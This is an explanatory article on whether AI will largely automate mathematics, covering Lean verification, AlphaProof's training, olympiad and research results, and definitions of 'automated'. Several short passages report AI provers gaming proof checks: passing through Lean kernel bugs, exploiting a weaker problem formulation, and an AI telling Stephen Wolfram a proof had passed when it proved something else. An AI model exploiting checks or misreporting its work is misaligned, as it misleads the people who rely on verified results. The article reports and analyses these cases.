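# Will mathematics be the first science to be largely automated by AI?

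## What it would mean to automate mathematics

Mathematicians have used computers for calculation since the 1940s. AI systems can now find proofs as well, and specialists disagree about how much mathematics people will still do. In 2019 Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist then at Google, predicted that computers would be better at mathematics than people within ten years, according to a post that April by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in the Lean community's chat forum. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has argued that people working with AI will dominate the subject for much longer. Comparing the two forecasts is hard without first settling what a machine would have to do to automate mathematics.

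### How a computer checks a proof

Research usually starts from an unanswered question. A mathematician works through small cases, notices a pattern and states it as a conjecture, a claim that seems true but has no proof yet. The search for a proof can take an afternoon or several decades, and it often ends with a different theorem from the one intended. Whoever finds a proof writes it up, referees read it for a journal, and other mathematicians decide whether to build on it.

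A proof is a chain of logical steps from axioms and known theorems to a new claim. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows that any finite list of primes is incomplete. Multiplying the listed primes together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves remainder 1 on division by each of them, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the list must lack at least one prime. Even this short proof relies on the fact about prime factors without proving it. Research papers leave out far more. Referees fill the gaps from their own knowledge, but they sometimes miss a gap that nobody can fill.

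A formal proof spells out every step in a computer language so exact that a program can check it. Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant. The one most used in the debate about AI is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean for programmers, opens with a tiny theorem, `theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2`. The keyword comes first, then a name, a colon and the statement, and the proof follows `:=`. A user who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place.

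Instead of typing out every logical step, people usually give commands called tactics, which Lean expands into elementary steps. Lean then checks those steps with a small program called the kernel, which does nothing else. According to Lean's reference manual, this design prevents a bug in a tactic from letting a false theorem pass, because the kernel must still accept whatever the tactic produces. Users can also draw on Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics formalized in Lean, which held more than 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions by May 2025. A new proof can cite any of them, so it doesn't have to start from the axioms.

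The kernel itself can have bugs. Lean's release notes (2026) for July 28 describe one, found by Ramana Kumar, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. One defence is to run several independently written kernels, and a June talk by Lean (2026) listed versions in C++, Rust and Lean's own language. Kumar showed that this defence has limits by exploiting the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in one of the independent checkers at the same time. Developers have fixed both bugs.

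An honest mathematician is unlikely to stumble on such a bug. AI provers are more likely to, because many of them learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries many answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. Here, any proof that passes the checker earns the reward, even if it exploits a bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs from the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed only because of a bug in older versions of Lean.

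### The gap between a statement and its meaning

A more ordinary problem remains even when the kernel works perfectly. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). A member of the Lean community (2024) explained to a beginner that subtraction takes two natural numbers and has to return a natural number, so it cannot return −1. Lean's documentation page *Natural numbers* includes a one-line proof that 5 − 10 = 0.

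Suppose somebody formalizes the claim "a − b is never negative" in Lean and declares a and b as natural numbers. The claim is false in ordinary arithmetic, since 2 − 3 is −1, but Lean's kernel will correctly accept a proof of it, because Lean defines a − b as 0 when a and b are natural numbers and b is larger. The same rule can make a true statement false. In ordinary arithmetic (a − b) + b = a, but with a = 2 and b = 3 Lean evaluates the left-hand side to 3. Somebody who notices either problem can fix it by declaring the numbers as integers.

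People often do not notice faults in formal statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over five widely used collections of formal problems and their variants, about 10,000 statements in all, and got 4,833 warnings, 796 of them about subtraction of natural numbers. This total is not an error rate, because most of the warnings were only about possible hazards and copies of the same collection were counted more than once. But for 398 of the warnings, the program could certify a fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The researchers then corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively.

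Careful review reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, begun at Google DeepMind. It consists of open and solved research problems and simpler statements that support them. People with relevant expertise review every contribution, but they have still had to fix 291 statements that did not express what their authors meant. Sometimes the original problem was itself flawed. Attempts to formalize one problem of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, number 978 in an online database, showed that it needed several extra conditions to make sense as a question.

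Another Erdős problem, number 124, shows how the gap can affect a claim about AI. The AI system Aristotle proved it in Lean, but according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. According to a milder account in *Formal Conjectures*, the formal statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof never used it. Both accounts could be right, since a proof can leave an extra hypothesis unused and still settle only the easier reading of a problem. Lean's kernel cannot check which reading Erdős intended.

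Somebody who knows the subject has to read a theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, even if nobody reads the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, warns that a user can give a complicated formula the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` even if it doesn't state the Riemann hypothesis. For famous problems, Mathlib supplies statements that its maintainers have checked. Reading only the statement and definitions is still much less work than reading the proof, because a statement may fill a few lines and its proof thousands of pages.

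### What happens after the proof

Mathematicians do more with a result than check it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, divides problem solving into five stages. Tao derives them by asking what would go wrong if people literally pursued the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. They would collect many wrong solutions, so the first stage, proof generation, needs a second, verification. They might then have correct proofs that nobody understands, so the third stage is exposition. The fourth is acceptance by the community, in which other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work. The last and slowest is canonicalization, in which mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one and add it to textbooks.

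Proof assistants help mainly with verification. Tao expects AI to get better at exposition, but he sees a risk that AI polishing may hide where the difficulty lies, which a human author's apologetic remark or unusually careful lemma shows the reader. He thinks acceptance and canonicalization will stay slow and human, because authors and their tools cannot do them on the community's behalf.

That last argument depends on who belongs to the community. *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (Harris, 2025) reports that Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton University, has sketched a future in which AI systems pose the questions, prove the theorems and review one another's papers. If AI systems are the readers, they could in principle accept the proofs too. Tao would reply that this misses the purpose of the work, and the essay quotes the geometer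 William Thurston, who measured success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". By Thurston's standard, a theorem that only machines understand is unfinished, though someone who wants it to design a cipher may not care whether people understand it.

### Three meanings of "automated"

Tao's essay also contains a template for claims about AI: at some point in the near future, some AI tools will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate, at some level of quality, at some expense and with some human supervision. Two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether "AI can do research mathematics" because they specify each "some" differently.

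Tao's own example is a claim with most of the blanks filled in. First Proof, an independent testing project, gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions the contributors knew but had never posted online. Experts refereed the answers, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Seven is the combined total for the four systems, so it could overstate what any one of them can do.

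The word "automated" is similarly loose, and people use it for at least three claims. It can mean that AI can prove harder theorems than any person can, that AI does most research without a person steering it, or, most sweepingly, that the field could do without mathematicians altogether. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in a *Nature* feature that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and others expect AI to make contributions autonomously at the level of the greatest mathematicians. That expectation combines the first two claims, but either could come true without the other. An AI that outperforms every mathematician might still work only on questions people give it, and many mediocre systems might produce routine papers without anyone directing them.

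To test ability, one could fix a list of open problems in advance and count, over a year or two, how many AI settles unaided and how many people settle. The 1,642 open conjectures in *Formal Conjectures* would be a reasonable start, although more than half of that collection's statements come from number theory and combinatorics. The claim would hold if AI settled most of the problems that anybody settled, across many fields, including problems on which specialists had spent years. One famous theorem would not be enough. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt points out that some colleagues who are far better mathematicians overall have not proved theorems that he has, and perhaps could not have proved them as quickly, because they approach problems differently. An AI system could likewise prove a famous theorem without being better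 than mathematicians overall.

AI directs most mathematical research if, in more than half of a sample of the year's new papers, an AI system chose the problem, decided when to abandon an approach, and judged the result worth publishing. The sample should include only papers that other researchers use, since AI could otherwise meet this test by writing many trivial ones. A disclosure that AI helped is not enough, because it would also cover a copilot, an AI that does parts of the research while a mathematician chooses the problems, directs the work and judges the result.

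Whether mathematicians are still needed is the hardest criterion to observe. The best evidence would probably be whether physicists, engineers and cryptographers get the new mathematics they rely on directly from AI, and whether the underlying theory keeps improving without mathematicians. Employment figures would mislead, because a university may keep mathematicians to teach or dismiss them to save money. Chess professionals still make a living because audiences want to watch people play, even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematics as both a humanistic and a scientific discipline, and for the humanistic part, asking whether anybody "needs" mathematicians may be as odd as asking whether anybody needs chess players.

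"Largely automated" comes closest to the claim about direction. A largely automated factory can still employ a few people, but we wouldn't call a factory automated if workers still had to operate its machines, even if those machines were stronger than any worker.

### Two definitions of "superhuman"

The term "superhuman AI mathematician" often appears in forecasts of AI's mathematical ability, but definitions differ. At a meeting in Heidelberg, Arora defined it as a system that "can prove more theorems than humans have" (Mols, 2025, *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician*). Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes a timed test in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. Given a mathematical problem, the AI must return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours if a human mathematician could have found an informal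 version in, say, ten years.

Read literally, Arora's bar is very low. A short program that proves 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 1 = 3, and so on overnight will produce more theorems than people have ever published, and Lean will accept every one. The program would fail Hilton's test on the first serious problem. Arora's count also ignores importance, so the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician working with AI proved in November 2026, counts the same as any other theorem.

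Arora presumably meant something more demanding. Mols describes the picture behind the definition, in which the theorems people have proved form a small region within the set of all possible theorems. On that reading, a superhuman system covers the whole human region and more. The two definitions still differ. A system that could eventually prove everything people have proved and more, but needed a year of computing for each hard theorem, would meet Arora's definition but exceed Hilton's time limit. And a system could pass Hilton's test without being able to produce anything like the classification of finite simple groups. That theorem took about a hundred mathematicians several decades, and Hilton's test does not require theorems that would take one person more than ten years.

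Hilton's version is more useful for judging progress because it limits time and ties difficulty to human effort. But nobody can tell whether a mathematician could have solved an open problem in ten years. In practice, a tester would have to use problems whose solutions are secret, as First Proof does, and few people keep ten years of work secret. Neither definition covers who chose the problem or any of Tao's stages after the first two.

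### What "first" compares

Some of the other sciences that AI might largely automate first, such as biology and chemistry, require experiments. Hilton argues that formal results are not the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences. Better theorems would therefore leave much of the work undone, and progress would depend more on programming, robotics and tasks without a clear right answer.

Theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how efficiently, will probably be automated at about the same time as mathematics. Its results are also theorems, and Hilton, who groups both fields with theoretical physics as the formal sciences, expects AI of this kind to upend all of them.

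AI research could also be the first science to be largely automated. Much of it is programming and experiments on computers, which don't require waiting for laboratory work, and an AI system that could do it might then speed up every other field, including mathematics. Hilton deliberately sets that possibility aside to ask whether mathematics would be automated ahead of other fields without it. The forecast therefore can't be used to determine whether mathematics will be automated before AI research.

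Comparing mathematics with other sciences also requires using the same meaning of "automated" throughout. Nobody concludes that biology is automated because an AI can predict the shapes of proteins better than any biologist, since that is only one task. Likewise, an AI's proof of a theorem that no mathematician could prove would not by itself show that mathematics is automated.

Mathematics is a science only in the older, broader sense of the word, which covers any organized body of knowledge that researchers extend by shared methods. Physicists and biologists test their claims against observation, while mathematicians prove theirs, and no measurement could overturn Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. If "science" meant only the study of nature, mathematics would not count as one, and it would make no sense to ask whether it will be the first to be largely automated.

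## Why machine-checked proof could put mathematics ahead of other sciences

In a July position paper, *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2019) predicted that machines would surpass humans "in general reasoning" in the next decade. He thought the best way to get there was to build a superhuman mathematician first, through autoformalization, in which AI translates ordinary written mathematics into formal statements and proofs. In his conclusions he was a little more cautious, predicting a "human level mathematical reasoning engine" in the next decade, which could lead to a superhuman one.

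Szegedy (2020), the version that Springer published the next year, softened the wording. It predicted that machines would "rival" people "in the coming years" rather than surpass them, according to a passage quoted in *Agda and machine learning*, a thread on the mailing list of another proof assistant. In Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, Michael Harris asked which humans Szegedy had in mind, since nearly all mathematicians fall short of a Fields Medallist. The closest thing to an answer is in the 2019 paper, where Szegedy asks whether an AI can learn to reason as well as the best humans in most established domains of mathematics. That standard demands so much breadth that an AI could prove several famous conjectures in number theory without meeting it.

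Szegedy's original ten-year prediction ran to 2029. In 2024 he moved the date up to 2026, according to 新智元's *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判：两千年英雄史彻底落幕* (2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on his posts on X. In February 2024 he also discussed a bet with François Chollet, creator of the Keras software library, and others. Szegedy's position was that a superhuman AI mathematician would exist by June 2026. The article mentions no agreed stakes or judge, so the discussion is evidence of Szegedy's confidence, but not that anyone won or lost a bet.

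The argument that AI will automate mathematics before other sciences has four premises:

1. A computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system in training a cheap and exact reward.
2. AI can translate human mathematics into formal language on a large scale, so the system has plenty to train on.
3. By searching for proofs and learning from those that pass the check, the system can improve beyond the human examples it started from.
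4. Other sciences have no comparable feedback.

If other sciences do have such feedback, AI could still become very good at mathematics, but mathematics would have no head start.

### Cheap and exact feedback

Proofs in ordinary language are hard to grade automatically. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), the *Nature* paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, describes the usual workarounds, which are to compare the final answer with a known one or to have a second, fallible AI compare the reasoning with a reference proof. Neither helps with a problem that nobody has solved. The proof checker Lean needs no reference proof, and checking millions of attempts takes only computing time.

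Szegedy pointed out that this reward is sparse. Most games of Go have a winner, so a system can learn something from nearly every game. It learns very little from a failed proof attempt, because Lean gives no partial credit for an argument that is nearly right, and a system that fails at everything has nothing to learn from. AlphaProof's developers addressed this by using an enormous supply of statements at all levels of difficulty, so that some were always just easy enough for the system to prove. They also rewarded disproofs, so that it could learn from false statements too.

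An AI might also cheat. HackerNoon's *Math in the Age of Machine Proof* notes that the argument assumes an AI can't fool the proof checker, but bugs in Lean's kernel show that it sometimes can. Lean's developers can fix such bugs, though, and they have added another checking tool called Comparator.

A harder problem to fix is that the reward is exact only for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, stresses that a formal proof can pass the check without contributing anything new to mathematics. A system rewarded only for valid proofs is not trained to prefer important theorems to dull ones. Szegedy conceded in 2019 that nobody knew how to define what makes a theorem interesting, and noted that what interested people a century ago may look trivial today. He proposed training on all of human mathematics, so that the system would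 learn what is interesting from what mathematicians had chosen to write about, but most of that mathematics exists only in ordinary language.

### Translating human mathematics

When Szegedy wrote, people had formalized very little mathematics. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, had taken more than 20 person-years. He thought people were highly unlikely to formalize a significant part of mathematics in the coming decades without automation.

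AI has since formalized a much harder proof, that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard started a community project to formalize it in Lean, which people expected to take years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had finished a complete formal proof in 11 days.

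Dozens of copies of Claude worked on it together, defining concepts and proving intermediate theorems. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that records which theorems depend on which, so that an agent can look up what to prove next. A researcher gave occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to prioritize. The result is 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents generated about six billion tokens (word fragments) to produce it.

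Buzzard reviewed the proof and concluded that the products of autoformalization "are now robust enough to be built upon". His conclusion matters because a system that translates single statements well may still be unable to formalize research. Min, He and colleagues argue that formalization has to cover whole theories, since nobody can state a target theorem until the axioms, definitions and lemmas behind it exist. Poiroux, of the startup Math Inc., made a similar point to Scientific American. The company's system Gauss had turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, working only from the paper, but he said Lean still lacked the building blocks for many other areas. The Fermat proof suggests that AI can now make missing building blocks itself, though this takes considerable computing. Smaller jobs take less. Anthropic researchers used three personal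 subscriptions to Claude to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, a classical result on sums of three primes, in three days.

Translation can still go wrong without anybody noticing. According to 新智元, an AI told Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, that a proof had passed the check when it had proved something other than what he wanted. How much this matters depends on the theorem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and a separate program confirmed that Claude's version matches the one in Mathlib. Wiles's argument uses elliptic curves, a special kind of cubic curve, but if Claude had defined those wrongly, the mistake could not have made Lean accept a false conclusion about whole numbers. At worst, Claude would have been unable to finish the proof. A theorem about elliptic curves themselves lacks this protection because its meaning depends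 on how they are defined.

Mistranslation does much less harm in training. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof's translator got 60% of 50 representative IMO problems right at the first attempt, and only a third of the combinatorics problems among them. But AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem, and learn from either result.

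Szegedy's main idea held up, but he had expected more trouble with translation. He warned that a translator trained on its own mistakes could get steadily worse, and he thought that direct translation from text was "unlikely to work". He proposed instead that a neural network turn an image of a page into a list of numbers representing its approximate meaning, and that the system then search for true formal statements with a similar meaning. DeepMind succeeded by translating the text directly. To guard against the translator getting worse, its engineers started from about 2,500 problems that experts had formalized by hand. In later rounds they kept a new translation as training material only if AlphaProof could prove it equivalent to an expert's.

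### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president of science, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that the company had been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018. Of DeepMind's accounts of how it trained its systems, the one for AlphaProof has the most useful detail for testing whether search and checking can take an AI beyond its human examples.

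The core of AlphaProof is a neural network with 3 billion parameters. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 examples from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. Each example paired the state of an unfinished proof with the tactic that the human author used next. At this point the network could imitate people. Meanwhile the translator turned about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. The main training then repeated the following loop:

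1. A program called the matchmaker picks a statement, decides at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it, and sets a computing budget. It favours statements that AlphaProof has rarely tried, or that it solves on some attempts and not on others.
2. The network receives the current state of the proof, suggests several tactics and estimates how many steps remain.
3. Lean runs the tactics. Invalid ones drop out, and the others lead to new states, from which the search continues. Most of the effort goes to the states that look closest to a finished proof.
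4. The attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, or when the budget runs out.
5. Successful attempts become training data, and AlphaProof discards the failures. Training adjusts the network towards the tactics that worked and improves its estimates of the steps remaining. Of this material, 90% comes from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs and 10% from Mathlib.

The scoring favours short proofs. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a simple chain of 12 tactics scores −12. When a tactic splits a goal into separate parts, only the longest part counts. If one part needs 3 more tactics and the other needs 8, the value is −8, not −11. This encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

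This stage used about 80,000 chip-days on Google's AI chips, equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days. Producing the translated problems took another 100,000 chip-days. During training, AlphaProof solved a growing share of problems it had never seen, and it ended up far better than the network that only imitated people. The final version solved about 30% of past non-geometry IMO problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search, so the gain came partly from the network learning which possibilities to try.

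For the hardest problems, AlphaProof does extra training on each problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof runs its training loop on them. This raised its success rate on the past IMO problems from 43.7%, with 12 chip-hours of ordinary search, to 58.3%, with 500 chip-days per problem.

These results support the claim that a system can improve beyond the examples it learned from, at least on competition problems. They are weaker evidence about research because, as Hubert and colleagues acknowledge, competition problems draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, while research mathematicians keep adding new ones. Even with the extra training, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

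### Whether the best systems still depend on formal proof

A position paper, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), called formal reasoning "indispensable" for taking AI in mathematics to the next level. For olympiad problems, this proved wrong within a year. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, both companies reached the gold-medal threshold in July 2025 using language models and methods they presented as more general than AlphaProof's. OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool, and the company said its training had gone beyond clear-cut rewards that a program can check.

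By 2026 the two approaches had partly merged. The Claude model that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem was a general-purpose model, not a specialized prover like AlphaProof. Anthropic reports that Claude has formalized many of its recent new results while still working out the proofs. Claude appears to use the partial formal proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it might use a numerical simulation. It can also reason in ordinary language, so Lean is one of several tools it uses. It is harder to tell how much the leading companies use Lean to reward their models in training, because they publish far less about their methods than DeepMind did about AlphaProof.

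This weakens Szegedy's explanation of why mathematics should come first. If general models can learn to prove theorems from looser rewards, the same training might work in fields that have no proof checker, and those fields could be automated soon after mathematics. Formal proof would still matter, but more because it would let mathematicians trust the many results they have no time to referee. It also doesn't remove some of the obstacles to research. In July 2025 Daniel Litt listed long-term planning, consistency and "unclear rewards" among the things that might keep AI from doing good research on its own (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lean can't supply a reward for asking good questions, because it only checks whether proofs are correct.

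### Feedback in other sciences

Drug discovery fits the argument well because drugs take a long time to test. A trial that measures how patients are doing after a year takes at least a year, however good the AI that designed the drug. AI can propose better candidates, and a company can test more of them at once, but a failed trial is still slow and expensive. Protein design is quicker. A program can score a new protein in moments, but the score is only a prediction, and somebody has to make the protein and measure whether it binds to its target.

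Biology could still be largely automated despite slow feedback if AI systems chose the experiments and robots carried them out. The delay mainly affects how fast AI can learn to do the work well.

Theoretical computer science has the same feedback as mathematics. In his 2019 paper, Szegedy counts everything that people can specify precisely as mathematics, which would include theoretical computer science.

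AI research is harder to rank because its feedback is faster than in biology but less exact than in mathematics. Researchers can train a small model and measure it within hours, but large experiments use a lot of expensive computing power, and a higher test score may not mean a better model. AI companies still have an obvious incentive to automate their own research before anybody else's.

Which field comes first therefore depends on what "automated" means. Mathematics and theoretical computer science are the strongest candidates to be the first sciences in which AI outperforms every person, because they don't have to wait for experiments. AI research could still be the first in which AI directs most of the work, if the companies' incentive to automate it outweighs the disadvantage of less exact feedback. Drug discovery is unlikely to be first in either sense.

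### Who backs the idea

Several startups are building businesses on formal proof, including Math Inc., Harmonic, which makes Aristotle, and Axiom. They have a commercial interest in impressive results, and Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reported that one of Axiom's recent proofs turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result. DARPA, the US military's research agency, provides public money through a programme called Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath). In slides published by the Topos Institute (2026), the head of expMath called the cost of formalizing the mathematical literature by hand prohibitive, even with much better collaboration, and presented autoformalization as a way to minimize human effort. Among philanthropic funders, the AI for Math Fund supports tools and datasets that mathematicians can share. Advocates of "guaranteed safe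 AI" want formal proofs to be easier to produce for a different reason. They hope to prove that a piece of software, and eventually an AI system, will do what its specification requires, although writing a formal definition of "safe" is much harder than writing down Fermat's equation. In TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), recorded when he was chief scientist at Morph Labs, Szegedy presented formal methods both as a path to safer AI and as a source of reliable data for training models to surpass human scientists.

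## What AI results show, from olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

### Olympiad medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year and requires full proofs, not just answers. Students work on them in two sessions of 4.5 hours. In 2024, Google DeepMind's Lean-based prover, AlphaProof, and a companion system for geometry together solved four of the problems and scored 28 points out of 42, the level of a silver medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, marked the answers by the contest's rules, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

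The systems had advantages that no student had. People translated the problems into formal language for them, and the systems took up to three days to solve some. According to Scientific American, Gowers wrote that students with that much time would undoubtedly have scored higher, though he expected the systems to get faster.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Google said its model had kept to the 4.5-hour limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the IMO's own graders had marked Google's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organizers could not verify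 how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped (AFP, 2025).

In July 2026, Huawei and the Chinese social media company RedNote both reported full marks of 42 points at the IMO, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to answer within a time limit. RedNote said that the test rules prohibited human intervention and that it had submitted its answers to the IMO's organizers for grading. Chen (2026) noted in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the company's model was the lightest in its family. The investor Deedy Das said that four other AI systems also scored 42 when he gave them the problems himself.

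Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had bet on this contest. In 2022 Christiano, who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, put the chance that an AI could win IMO gold by 2025 at less than 8%. Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt jumps, put it above 16%. Yudkowsky won, but both had thought gold unlikely. He had given the outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had, which is only mild evidence for his wider view of AI progress.

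Olympiad problems are unlike research, which is the usual argument against reading much into these scores. A strong student can solve an olympiad problem in a few hours with techniques that contestants practise, and the people who set it guarantee that a solution exists. A research problem may need hundreds of pages or a concept that nobody has invented, and the conjecture may be false. These differences did not hold AI back for long. In July 2025 Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune that AI was less than a year from helping mathematicians solve open research problems. The first well-known problem was solved with AI ten months later.

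### Tests with unpublished problems

Research ability is hard to test fairly. If a solution is already online, an AI may have seen it in training, and if nobody knows a solution, examiners have nothing to compare an answer with. First Proof avoids both difficulties by using problems whose solutions are known but unpublished. Its second batch tested models available to the public on 28 May 2026, and AI systems solved seven of the ten problems. Referees judged exposition as well as correctness and passed an answer only if it needed at most minor revisions, which is close to what a journal would ask.

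Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, seven successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. Somebody had also already solved every problem, so, as at the olympiad, a solution was guaranteed to be within reach.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, instead built its FrontierMath benchmark from problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch can therefore grade many models with little effort, but a model can get credit for a correct answer reached by a faulty argument. When Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch has since added a collection of open problems, whose answers no model can have memorized.

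Most evidence about AI and research comes from announcements, not controlled tests. Tao warns that companies announce successes and not failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used and how much people helped. An announced solution may also already be in the literature. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, which is useful to mathematicians but is not the same as producing new proofs. Weil deleted the post.

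### From one disproof to hundreds of papers

The next prominent claim about an Erdős problem was correct. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, so that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, it eventually stays below n raised to that exponent. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed the bound. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). No large language model had previously settled even a "somewhat famous" problem, as Williams (2026) put it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

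Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, posted it in July. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers into equally many new ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volumes near each point. If this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible near every point, and the conjecture was that the whole map is then reversible too. The counterexample has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different inputs to the same output, so it is not reversible.

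*Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge. By the next morning in London, somebody had checked the example in Lean. Checking it takes only routine algebra, but Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to have found it.

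A counterexample can be short, but Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet create a delicate proof of 150 pages, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. AI passed that limit less than two months later.

On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. OpenAI said it can, and released a complete Lean proof and a manuscript in ordinary mathematical language.

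Hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted results from a rival effort with Alpöge. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Buckmaster had Lean proofs of the three results he posted, but held back another because its verification hadn't finished. Critics accused OpenAI of bullying the pair, Williams reported, and a wider argument followed over how to divide credit between people and machines. The Lean proof records each logical step but not where the ideas came from, so it could not settle that argument. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, that a singularity can arise even without an external force on the fluid.

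OpenAI's next release was much larger. On 6 October it published 722 papers on 372 open problems and said it had given its model about 4,000 problems in all, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Because OpenAI gave the total, outsiders could estimate a success rate this time. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems the model tried.

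This is far below seven out of ten, which supports part of the old argument about contests. AI does much better when somebody has already made sure that a problem is within reach. But the 4,000 were major open problems that specialists had failed to answer, so it would be misleading to call 6% a poor result. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000.

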